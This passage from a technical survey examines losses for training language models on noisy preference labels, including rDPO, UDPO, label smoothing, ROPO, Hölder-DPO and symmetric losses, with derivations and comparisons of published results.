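The corrected loss has no lower bound because it is built on the logistic loss. Applying the same formula to IPO's squared loss gives m² − m / (1 − 2e) plus a constant, which has a lower bound. The correction then only raises the target, from 0.5 to 0.625 at e = 0.1, which exactly offsets the shrinkage that 10% noise causes.

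### The price of correction and the wrong noise rate

Removing the bias does not restore the information that flips destroy. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected reward of the rDPO model falls short of the best model's by at most an amount proportional to

[1 / (1 − 2e)] × sqrt(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The factor is 1.25 at 10% noise, 1.67 at 20% and 5 at 40%. Keeping the same guarantee requires its square times as many pairs, as in Im and Li's analysis of early training.

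The theorem covers models whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from normalisation, and assumes that the reference model's completions cover the relevant features well. For neural networks, the bound on the parameters contains a term that more data does not remove. The paper gives no corresponding bound for ordinary DPO on noisy labels, so the theorem does not establish how much the correction improves on ordinary DPO.

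It also assumes the noise rate is known. The next table gives the average balance point for various assumed rates when the true rate is 10% and all annotators would choose the same completion.

| Assumed rate e | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | no limit, and a push of at least 0.17 |

Underestimating the noise rate leaves rDPO between DPO and the full correction. Overestimating it makes the average margin grow at a steady rate, even on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

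In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune e. On HH-RLHF they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on test pairs. Earlier estimates from relabelling and reward-model ensembles had suggested about 25% noise in that dataset. Either those estimates include many labels that were not flipped at random, or the best e depends on more than the noise rate. The test labels also contain errors, so test accuracy is a poor guide for choosing e.

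### Unbiased DPO

A third way to use a noise rate is to take the loss behind FA-DPO and RE-PO, −log[(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)] with p = sigmoid(m), and use one e for all pairs. This is the exact loss for labels flipped at a uniform rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first derive this loss and use Jensen's inequality to show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on it. They then reject both losses because neither averages to the clean DPO loss.

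Yet a loss can have its minimum in the right place without averaging to the clean loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from the distortion that flips cause, invert it, and arrive at

−log[(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], where a = e / (1 − e).

They call it Unbiased DPO (UDPO). Apart from a constant, it is the exact loss just described.

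UDPO and rDPO have the same optimum on average. If annotators' recorded labels favour A with probability P_noisy, both give A the probability

(P_noisy − e) / (1 − 2e),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Their gradients are very different, however. With e = 0.1, UDPO's weight is 0.12 at m = −4, peaks at 0.5 near m = −1.1, and falls to 0.016 at m = 4. UDPO's loss also has a lower bound.

Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO still leads to the correct solution when e is at least the true noise rate and below one half. In their test on a single simulated pair, a setting for 40% noise also worked at 20%. But the proof assumes that the better completion would win every comparison without noise. If 80% of annotators prefer A and no labels are flipped, assuming e = 0.1 leads to a preference of 87.5%, and any e of 0.2 or more leads to certainty. The model still ranks the two completions correctly,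 but the correction counts real disagreement as error. rDPO exaggerates the preference in the same way. At e = 0.3 it also keeps an average upward push of at least 0.25 on such a pair, whereas UDPO's push fades. This makes UDPO safer when the noise rate is uncertain.

### How the losses perform

In the oldest test, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, trained a simulated walking robot with reward models learned from 500 comparisons, 10% of them flipped. Following earlier work on learning from human preferences, they replaced the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. They reported "marginal" gains over five runs. This fits the formulas, since smoothing of 0.05 reduces the weight of a flipped label by only 0.05. Apart from the use of preference comparisons, the task has little in common with training a language model.

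Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews. GPT-2 Large continued the first 20 tokens of a review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the goal was to write something positive. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 for DPO on the noisy labels, 0.83 for conservative DPO, 0.82 for IPO and 0.90 for SLiC.

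These conditions are close to ideal for the correction, because the flips were random, the researchers chose the flip rate, and all the pairs trained the same behavior. If conservative DPO also used e = 0.4, its poor result is unsurprising, because the noise and the smoothing together would have left almost no margin to learn. Smoothing did help with a separate reward model, raising the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87, though the corrected loss reached 0.94.

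Tests on ordinary preference data are more relevant. Wang and colleagues trained two small models on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries after flipping 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels, and two 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback without flipping any. GPT-5 compared each model's answers with those from before preference training. The next table shows each method's difference from DPO in percentage points. The first two rows come from HH-RLHF tests by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, who flipped no labels and measured the improvement in win rate over the starting model.

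| Study, data and model | Smoothed | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, HH-RLHF, GPT-2 Large | −3.9 | +2.1 | – |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | −6.6 | +5.4 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, average of six settings, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.7 | +13.3 | +14.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, average of six settings, Qwen 3 1.7B | −2.3 | +8.6 | +13.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | −2.3 | +6.7 | +8.9 |
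| Wang and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Qwen 3 8B | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.3 |

Smoothing made DPO slightly worse in every row, and both corrections did better than DPO. Robustness to noise explains only part of this improvement. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, UDPO beat DPO by 14 points with no added flips and by 21 points with 40% of labels flipped. Errors in the original labels may account for some of the 14-point lead. rDPO's constant push may also move the model further from the reference, which could raise its win rate against the starting model whether or not any labels are wrong.

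rDPO does not always outperform DPO. In the experiments with PerpCorrect, it was far better than DPO on Golden HH but worse at every noise rate on the human-written conversations of OASST1. On UltraFeedback, Wang and colleagues found that rDPO's correction lowered the win rate of answers chosen by a Llama reward model from 68.9% to 63.6%, but raised it from 54.3% to 63.9% for a Qwen reward model. The UDPO form of the loss raised the win rate for both, to 72.5% with Llama and 64.6% with Qwen.

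### Smoothing with and without a reference model

Smoothing may suit some losses better than it suits DPO. In *Margin Dynamics*, Xu and colleagues added smoothing to SimPO, which uses no reference model and scores a completion by its average log-probability per token. They call the result TPO-S. With e fixed at 0.05, they trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using five random seeds. They measured accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test that needs no AI judge.

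| Loss | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.1% | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| DPO with smoothing | 64.1% | 59.8% | 70.6% |
| SimPO | 66.5% | 60.9% | 73.9% |
| SimPO with smoothing (TPO-S) | 66.8% | 61.4% | 76.5% |

Label smoothing lowered DPO's score by 1.0 point on average and raised SimPO's by 1.1. Most of SimPO's gain comes from Ministral, and its gain on the DeepSeek model is well within the variation between seeds. The researchers did not flip any additional labels, so the experiment measures smoothing's effect as a general regularizer, not as a remedy for wrong labels.

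They argue that smoothing hurts performance under DPO because the frozen reference already limits the margin, so smoothing removes useful gradient. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that DPO margins on clean data grow into the hundreds or beyond.

TPO-S also seems unlikely to work by stopping at a target. With beta = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the formula gives a stationary point at a gap of about 29. In SimPO's units, the average token of the chosen completion would have to be trillions of times as probable as that of the rejected one. The final margins fell steadily as e rose, from 1,605 at e = 0.01 to 341 at e = 0.2, but values this large make sense only as totals over whole completions. Training may therefore never have come near the stationary point. Smoothing would slow the growth of the margins anyway, because it subtracts e from the gradient weight of every pair. Accuracy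 stayed between 49% and 52% in this sweep, so the exact value of e hardly affected it.

### A soft label for each pair

A single e softens every label by the same amount, whether the label is a blatant mistake or the pair is a near-tie. A developer who knows roughly what share of annotators would prefer each completion can vary the target from pair to pair. *Secrets of RLHF, Part II* softened labels according to the gap between the two completions' scores from its ten reward models. Researchers have since studied how soft each label should be.

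Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose a share q of annotators prefers A, but the dataset has only one label for the pair. If the model's probability for A is p, the ideal push towards A is q − p. A smoothed label gives 1 − e − p if it favours A and e − p if it favours B. The expected squared error is

q × (1 − e − q)² + (1 − q) × (e − q)²,

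which is smallest at e = 2q × (1 − q). With no smoothing the push is right on average but varies most, and with e = 0.5 it does not depend on the label at all.

For q = 0.8, the best e for a single noisy step is 0.32, more than the share of annotators who disagree. But if training continued with this e and plenty of data, the model would settle at a probability of 61% instead of 80%. A different measure of error gives e = min(q, 1 − q), which is 0.2 here and leads to a final probability of 68%. Both are cases of the double discount, so strong smoothing makes sense only when data is scarce enough for variance to be the larger problem. Huang and colleagues found lower average test losses with the second choice of e in small logistic regressions, where they knew q.

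In real preference data, q is unknown. The paper's method groups pairs by the model's confidence and sets e for each group to the fraction of labels that contradict the model. This needs no extra computation, and the paper reports results competitive with DPO with fixed smoothing on models of 7 and 15 billion parameters. The method's weakness is that the model contradicts fewer flipped labels as it memorises them, so the smoothing weakens when it would be most useful.

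*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces the mixture of losses with a mixture of probabilities. Let s be the estimated share that prefers the first completion, between 0.5 and 1. The method, GDPO, replaces the first completion's probability with π(first)^s × π(second)^(1 − s), and the second's with the same expression with s and 1 − s exchanged. It does this for both the trained model and the reference. When the logarithms are subtracted, each completion keeps a factor of s − (1 − s), so the loss becomes

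L((2s − 1) × m).

At m = 0, GDPO gives the same push as a smoothed loss with e = 1 − s, but the two differ at other margins. For s = 0.55, the smoothed loss gives a push of 0.53 at m = −4 and −0.43 at m = 4, which moves the margin toward its target of 0.2. GDPO gives 0.06 and 0.04, so the pair has little influence at any margin, and the loss sets no target margin.

The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. The table shows how often the same judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of PaLM 2-L.

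| Dataset | DPO | Smoothing with soft labels | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Plans for everyday tasks | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| The same plans, without labels of 0.8 or above | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Smoothing did worst where moderate labels were most common. Yet on the planning data it was the best of the three at predicting the judge's preferences, averaged over three sets of test pairs. The paper attributes this contrast to a mismatch between fitting preferences and writing good text. A model that accurately fits an 80% preference stays closer to the reference model, and if the reference model's most likely answer is poor, the trained model may still write it. If this explanation is right, a smaller beta might recover part of what smoothing loses.

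These results provide little evidence about flipped labels. DPO trained on the judge's majority verdicts, so none of its labels were wrong by the standard of the final evaluation. With real annotators, a developer would have to estimate s from a few votes or from a judge whose biases would affect both the direction and the strength of the label.

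## Losses that go flat when the model contradicts the label

rDPO increases every label's gradient weight. Other losses reduce a label's gradient weight when the model strongly contradicts it. They need neither a noise rate nor a list of suspect pairs, but they also reduce the weight of any correct labels that the model strongly contradicts.

### Bounded and redescending influence

The idea of a loss that goes flat comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data is bad. Suppose ten measurements lie close to 5 and someone adds an eleventh by mistake. A value of 1,000 raises the mean by about 90, and a value of 10,000 raises it by about 900, so one bad value can have unlimited influence on the mean. The median moves by the same small amount in both cases, so the bad value's influence on it is bounded. With a redescending estimator, a value far from the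 rest loses influence as it moves further out, until it has practically none.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies this idea to preference losses. It calculates how fast the trained parameters move as the share of flipped labels rises from zero. This rate is proportional to the gradient of a flipped pair under a model trained on clean labels. If the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded, whether a flipped label's influence stays bounded or fades depends on the gradient weight as the margin falls towards minus infinity. DPO's weight approaches 1, so the influence is bounded but never fades. The weight approaches 1 − e for conservative DPO and (1 − e) / (1 − 2e) for rDPO, where e is the assumed noise rate, and it grows without bound for IPO.

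The paper prints conservative DPO with a minus sign between its two terms, which turns it into rDPO without the rescaling. At a positive margin such as m = 4, with e = 0.1, the printed formula pushes the margin up with a gradient of size 0.114, while the correct formula pushes it down with a gradient of size 0.082. At large negative margins, the gradient's size approaches 1 − e with either sign, because the second term's slope vanishes there.

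The paper also concludes that no earlier DPO variant is redescending, which seems wrong for Dr. DPO, the older reweighting method. The paper's proof divides a flipped pair's weight by the average over flipped pairs only, so the weight cannot vanish for all of them. The Dr. DPO loss divides by the average over the whole dataset, which stays well above zero when most pairs are clean, so the flipped pair's weight goes to zero. When the method's setting beta′ is 1, minimising the Dr. DPO loss over a dataset is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss.

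### Why symmetric losses keep the right order

The sigmoid loss is also symmetric: L(m) + L(−m) is a constant, K. Let m be the margin measured against the correct label. If a share epsilon of labels flip at random, the expected loss is

(1 − epsilon) × L(m) + epsilon × L(−m) = (1 − 2 × epsilon) × L(m) + epsilon × K.

When the noise rate epsilon is below 50%, the expected loss on noisy labels is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. Models therefore rank in the same order by expected loss on noisy labels as by average loss on clean ones, so the best model stays the same and the developer doesn't need to know epsilon.

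A loss can be symmetric or redescending without being both. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, is symmetric but gives every pair the same weight. The Savage loss, 1 / (1 + e^m)², is redescending but not symmetric. If similar pairs share one margin, the Savage loss balances at the same margin as DPO. In the handwritten-digit experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, flipping 20% of labels lowered accuracy with the unhinged loss only from 77.7% to 74.0%, but its accuracy was already poor before the flips. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 86.8% with the ramp loss, which is symmetric and flat outside margins of −1 to 1, and from 89.8% to 73.9% with the logistic loss.

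Symmetric losses preserve which completion wins but not by how much. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the sigmoid loss's average push toward A at margin m is 0.2 × sigmoid(m) × sigmoid(−m). This is positive at every margin, so with enough training the model treats a 60% preference as a certainty. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks completions correctly, the best model under that reward improves on the reference model. Their proof assumes unlimited data that covers every pair of completions.

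They also extend the noise result to flips that are more common in one direction, such as those of an annotator who favours the completion shown first. If the order is random, such flips are equivalent to uniform ones. This equivalence does not hold for their motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's completions over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Suppose 30% of honest labels on a pair favour GPT-4 and the annotator reverses 40% of the others. The recorded share for GPT-4 is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%, and any loss that follows the majority learns the wrong order. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes noise unrelated to the content of the pair.

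The losses were tested by training Llama 3.2 3B for one pass on 20,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that GPT-4o-mini preferred to reference answers.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO with the true rate | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
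| ROPO's loss alone | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every column, but about half of its lead at 40% noise was present without added flips. rDPO gained nothing even though it was given the true noise rate. The ten random seeds for each figure varied only the sampling of answers, so the results don't show how much separate training runs would differ.

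### A worked case with Soft-TAC

Soft-TAC is a similar loss for reward models in games and simulated robotics. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) derive it from Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings order the same way and subtracts those they order differently. The loss on a pair is 1 − tanh(alpha × m), where alpha sets the steepness. This equals 2 × sigmoid(−2 × alpha × m), so Soft-TAC is a rescaled sigmoid loss.

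Suppose a reward model ranks four similar comparisons correctly, each with a gap of 2, but one of the labels is flipped. With alpha = 1, the margin is 2 for the three correct labels and −2 for the flipped one. The average of the tanh values is (3 − 1) / 4 × 0.964 = 0.48, and the loss is 0.52.

| Loss | Push from three correct labels | Push from the flipped label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | +0.358 | −0.881 | −0.523 |
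| Soft-TAC | +0.212 | −0.071 | +0.141 |

The logistic loss pulls the gap back towards 1.1, its balance point at 25% noise, while Soft-TAC keeps increasing it.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that the best reward function stays the same even if the flip probability varies between pairs, as long as it is below one half for each pair. The proof requires a reward function that agrees with every true preference, and takes alpha to infinity. In that limit the loss becomes a step with no slope on either side, so gradient descent can't use it, and in practice they use a finite alpha. Soft-TAC matched or outperformed the logistic loss on three standard control tasks, and in the driving game *Gran Turismo 7* it captured different driving styles better.

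### ROPO keeps part of the DPO loss

ROPO mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses. With a strength setting a of at least 1, its gradient weight is

4a / (1 + a)² × sigmoid(−m) × (1 + a × sigmoid(m)).

The first factor scales the maximum weight to 1. As m falls towards minus infinity, sigmoid(m) approaches 0 and the weight approaches 4a / (1 + a)², which is above 0, so ROPO is not redescending. This limit is 0.49 for a = 6, 0.25 for a = 14 and 0.12 for a = 30. Liang and colleagues used a = 14 in their main experiments, so even the most strongly contradicted label keeps a quarter of the maximum weight.

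ROPO's loss is also not fully symmetric, so flipped labels still limit the margin. If similar pairs share one margin and 20% of the labels are flipped, the margin settles at 3.8 for ROPO with a = 14, compared with 1.4 for DPO. Liang and colleagues deliberately keep the logistic part because it gives softer preference probabilities, which might protect minority views, and because its strong weighting may help on clean data.

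The method also filters the data. Its formal objective gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fixes the sum of the weights, and minimises the weighted loss over both the weights and the model. For a given model, the best choice is to keep the pairs with the lowest losses at weight 1 and give the rest 0. ROPO therefore alternates between two steps:

1. It trains the model on the pairs it has kept.
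2. It scores the pairs and drops those with the highest losses, 20% in the main experiments.

To avoid losing the dropped prompts, the method samples new answers from the model and pairs each with both original completions, always labelling the model's answer as rejected. It adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. If both original completions are bad, as in the burglary conversation from HH-RLHF, the model's answer may be better and the label wrong. Choosing the lowest loss also favours pairs that the model already ranks as labelled, from which it has little left to learn.

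Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid part can separate clean from flipped pairs even if the model is almost 50 percentage points from its optimum. The logistic, sigmoid and ROPO losses all fall as the margin rises, so for a given model they rank pairs identically and would drop the same 20%. The sigmoid part's benefit must therefore come from its effect on training.

The next table shows that most of the benefit under noise came from the loss. It gives the share of answers from Mistral 7B, after training on UltraFeedback, that GPT-4 preferred to answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

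| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

At 40% noise, the loss added 3.7 points and filtering another 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without added label flips, the loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO, but this comparison is weak because other researchers trained the DPO model.

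The largest gains were on summaries of Reddit posts. With Llama 2 7B, flipping 40% of labels lowered DPO's win rate against reference summaries from 56.8% to 35.2%, while the full ROPO method stayed at about 79%. ROPO led by 22 points even without added flips, so resistance to those flips can't explain most of the difference. That initial lead may come from errors in the original labels, the new pairs or other differences in training, and the UltraFeedback ablation doesn't show which.

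### Hölder-DPO

Hölder-DPO, the method that Fujisawa and colleagues propose, starts from the fact that DPO fits the recorded preferences by minimising a KL divergence. They replace it with the density power divergence, a standard tool of robust statistics that gives little weight to data the model finds improbable. With s = sigmoid(m), the loss is

−(1 + gamma) × average of s^gamma + gamma × average of s^(1 + gamma).

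In their theorem, the first term multiplies DPO's weight by s^gamma. The second term is a sum over all possible data and does not depend on which labels were flipped. But nobody can compute that sum, so the actual algorithm replaces it with an average over the training pairs. The second term then also acts on each flipped pair, and differentiating the loss gives a weight of

gamma × (1 + gamma) × s^gamma × (1 − s)².

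The table compares the two versions at gamma = 2, the default, with the other losses.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| ROPO, a = 14 | 0.306 | 0.996 | 0.066 |
| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Hölder-DPO, factor in the theorem | 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.017 |
| Hölder-DPO, as trained | 0.0019 | 0.375 | 0.0019 |

The weight goes to zero at large negative margins in both versions. In the theorem's version, a pair at m = 4 has about 55 times the weight of one at m = −4, but in the trained version the two weights are equal. At gamma = 2 the trained loss is symmetric, since 3s² − 2s³ and the same expression with 1 − s in place of s add up to 1. At gamma = 1 it is the Savage loss minus a constant. Changing gamma therefore also changes whether random flips leave the best model unchanged.

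The theory's two main assumptions are that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the clean preference probabilities exactly, and that close to that setting, s^gamma is almost zero on average for flipped labels. The second assumption is reasonable for clear pairs but fails on near-ties. If 95% of annotators prefer the better completion, a flipped label has s = 0.05, so with gamma = 2, s^gamma is 0.0025. If only 60% prefer it, s^gamma is 0.16 for a flipped label, compared with 0.36 for the correct one.

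### Estimating the noise rate from the model's confidence

Fujisawa and colleagues also estimate how many labels are wrong. If the loss ignores flipped labels, the model fits only the clean share of the data. They therefore multiply the model's probabilities by an adjustable factor and use its best value as an estimate of the clean share. The exact formula again contains a sum over all possible data. Replacing the sum with an average over the training pairs gives a ratio that is never below 1, so they multiply it by the average of s:

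clean share = average of s × average of s^gamma / average of s^(1 + gamma).

The estimate is exact when the model gives every clean label s = 1 and every flipped label s = 0. The paper then writes the noise rate as min{0, 1 − clean share}, which is always zero because its lemma shows that the clean share cannot exceed 1. The intended function must be max.

The estimate depends on how much s varies between pairs, and flipped labels are only one cause of that variation. Suppose gamma is 2. If 20% of labels are flipped and the model gives s = 0.9 for clean labels and s = 0.1 for flipped ones, the estimate is 18%. If those values are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the estimate is 9%. If no labels are flipped, but half the pairs are near-ties with s = 0.5 and the other half have s = 0.95, the estimate is 15%.

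The main test with known flips used the film-review task from the rDPO experiments. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, conservative DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every noise rate from 10% to 40%. Its estimates of the noise rate were accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. The next table shows the effect of gamma when 40% of labels were flipped. The last two columns follow from the paper's estimates and precision, because the method flags as many pairs as it estimates to be flipped.

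| gamma | Average reward | Estimated noise | Precision | Flips caught | Noise left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 10% |

The default had the best precision but missed nearly half of the flips. A gamma of 6 would have left a much cleaner dataset, but a developer who doesn't know the noise rate can't tell which value gives the right estimate.

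Detection of flipped labels was almost perfect on Golden HH with two small models. This dataset is an easy case because GPT-4 wrote the chosen completions. A flipped label puts GPT-4's text in the rejected position, so a model can find flips by recognising the writing style. OASST1 is a harder test. With 40% of its labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with DPO. A 12-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but its list of models names GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model.

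The researchers then applied the method to HH-RLHF without flipping any labels. Using the 2.8-billion-parameter model phi-2, they estimated a noise rate of about 25%, the highest of three datasets. This agrees with earlier estimates, but the agreement is weak evidence because the method can err in either direction. With the same gamma, it had estimated 24% noise in the film-review test when the true rate was 40%, and near-ties could raise the estimate.

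Removing the flagged pairs from HH-RLHF improved the win rate of every method tested. Plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Fujisawa and colleagues suggest that simpler methods learn better once the noise is gone, and recommend Hölder-DPO as a filter as well as a training loss. But better results after cleaning don't prove that the removed labels were wrong. Dropping near-ties and pairs with two bad replies could also help, and the paper does not compare the filter with removing a random quarter of the data.

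### POWER-DL and rarely compared completions

POWER-DL, from *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024), changes the label instead of the shape of the loss. It addresses completions that appear in few comparisons. A good one may lose its only comparison by chance, and training on that label makes the model worse. The method is meant to make such pairs stop contributing gradient before they have changed the model much.

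In their simplified setting, a dataset compares two completions repeatedly. Let q be the share of labels that favour B, p the model's probability of preferring B, and l a label value that starts at 1. The push towards B is proportional to

(2q − 1) × l + (1 − q) − p,

multiplied by how often the dataset compares the two. With l = 1 this is q − p, the ordinary push. POWER-DL moves l a little at each step towards the "stationary label"

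(p − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1),

at which the push is zero. On a rarely compared pair, the label reaches this value before the model has changed much. On a common pair, the model learns the recorded preference first.

Suppose the model starts with p = 10% and 80% of labels favour B. If the label's update rate is 100 times the margin's, solving the two equations together gives a final p of 10.1%. If the margin's rate is 100 times the label's, p ends at 77%. The outcome depends on how often the dataset compares the pair, so the model would still learn a systematic error repeated across many labels. Most preference datasets record one label per pair, so extra support for that label can come only from similar pairs.

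Rashidinejad and Tian did not add flipped labels in their main experiments, so the results do not show how POWER-DL handles them. Across four settings with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, POWER-DL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.5 to 13.0 points above DPO's, while ROPO's was 0.2 to 2.7 points above. Without the changing labels, POWER-DL scored 2.0 to 3.6 points lower. These results suggest that the changing labels help in general, although most of the 13-point gain came from other parts of the loss.

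### Correct labels that the model rejects

A redescending loss gives a flipped label and a correct one the same weight if both contradict the model by the same margin. Suppose a model has learned from most pairs that longer answers are better, so a pair that correctly favours the shorter answer has a margin of m = −4. If only that pair's own gradient moved its margin, and all losses had the same weight at m = 0, the margin would take 3 times as long to return to 0 with ROPO as with DPO, 6 times as long with the sigmoid loss and 43 times as long with Hölder-DPO at gamma = 2. The same delay is useful when the label is wrong, because it stops the model from memorising the error.

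DPO margins start at 0, so a correct label starts with substantial weight even if the starting model strongly prefers the wrong answer. Without a reference model, a redescending loss can give that label almost no weight from the first step. If the starting model gives the correct completion a log-probability 30 lower than the other one and beta is 0.1, a loss that uses raw log-probabilities starts at a margin of −3. Hölder-DPO's formula would give the pair only 3% of the weight it would have at a margin of 0. HyPO would also start at −3, because it drops the reference term when the reference model favours the rejected completion.

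High values of gamma add another problem. If similar pairs share a margin and gamma is above 2, the average push points towards the wrong completion whenever the margin is below

−log((1 − epsilon) / epsilon) / (gamma − 2).

At 40% noise and gamma = 8, this threshold is only slightly below zero, at −0.07. If other training moved a group of pairs below it, their margin would keep moving the wrong way, even though 60% of their labels are correct. DPO would bring the same group back to a margin of 0.4. At gamma = 2, the margin always moves the right way when noise is below 50%, but it may move too slowly to matter if it starts out very negative.

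ROPO answers the objection by keeping some weight on labels the model contradicts, so they keep influencing training, but flipped labels do too. In its formal procedure, a dropped pair can also return in a later round if the model learns the right preference from similar pairs. Rashidinejad and Tian argue instead that the starting model deserves more trust than a few chance comparisons. This is sensible when the starting model is strong, but it also preserves a weak model's mistakes. Fujisawa and colleagues accept that their method treats the majority view as correct and minority views as noise, and they advise against using it where minority views matter.

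Tests without added label flips give mixed evidence on how much a flat loss hurts performance. ROPO's loss alone did slightly worse than DPO on UltraFeedback in the ROPO paper, but better than DPO in experiments by Nishimori and colleagues. Average win rates could also hide worse results on a small group of pairs whose labels are unusual but correct. A better test would take pairs with verified labels that the model ranks wrongly by a large margin, and measure how many it ranks correctly after training with each loss.

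One of the pairs that Hölder-DPO removed from HH-RLHF may have been labeled correctly. A user asks where to hide a camera or tracker in someone's belongings, and both replies give advice. The annotator chose the less informative reply. Fujisawa and colleagues call this a flipped label because the other reply is more helpful. But HH-RLHF also contains comparisons for harmlessness, and by that standard the annotator was right. A developer who uses Hölder-DPO as a filter can review such pairs before deleting them, but one who uses it as the training loss has to record each pair's weight to find out which labels barely affect training.

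## Near-ties as a problem and as a source of information

Corrected and redescending losses both assume that one of the two possible labels is right. On an exact tie neither is, so reversing the label can't help. Developers often discard such pairs, but knowing that two completions are equally good is useful, and a loss can be designed to use it.

### One label pushes, two labels pull back

Suppose two completions are equally good and differ only in length, and the annotator happens to mark the longer one as chosen. DPO increases the margin m with weight sigmoid(−m), which is never zero. If no other pair reduces the margin, it grows without limit, although the correct margin is 0.

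Now add the same pair with the opposite label. As shown earlier, the two pushes cancel at m = 0. The average of the two losses is

½ × [log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)],

and its slope is

½ × [sigmoid(m) − sigmoid(−m)] = ½ × tanh(m / 2).

The curvature, the derivative of this slope, is sigmoid(m) × sigmoid(−m), which equals 0.25 at m = 0 (0.5 if the two losses are added instead of averaged). The loss therefore has a stationary point at zero but no flat region around it. Near zero, the pull back toward zero is about m / 4, so a small margin halves every 2.8 of the time units used earlier. At m = 2, a single label would push the margin up by 0.12, whereas the two labels together pull it down by 0.38.

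A single label's loss has the same curvature at m = 0, but its slope there is −0.5, so training keeps increasing the margin. Adding the opposite label cancels the slope and leaves the curvature unchanged. It also keeps the loss on a tie from falling below log 2 (about 0.693), so a developer who adds many ties should expect a higher average training loss even when training goes well.

A developer can instead give each tie one random label. The average gradient is the same, but at m = 0 each label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5 with a random sign. These gradients cancel only across ties from which the model learns the same thing. If the model memorises one tie's label, that pair's margin grows as any other pair's would.

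The pull towards zero also depends on the loss. Two opposite labels on the same pair cancel out under a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid loss, so a developer who adopts such a loss to resist flipped labels can't use ties this way.

### Evidence for dropping close pairs

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping pairs of similar responses in DPO training data. They note that the Llama 3 developers discarded such pairs before DPO, and that the Qwen2 team paired only the best and worst of several samples.

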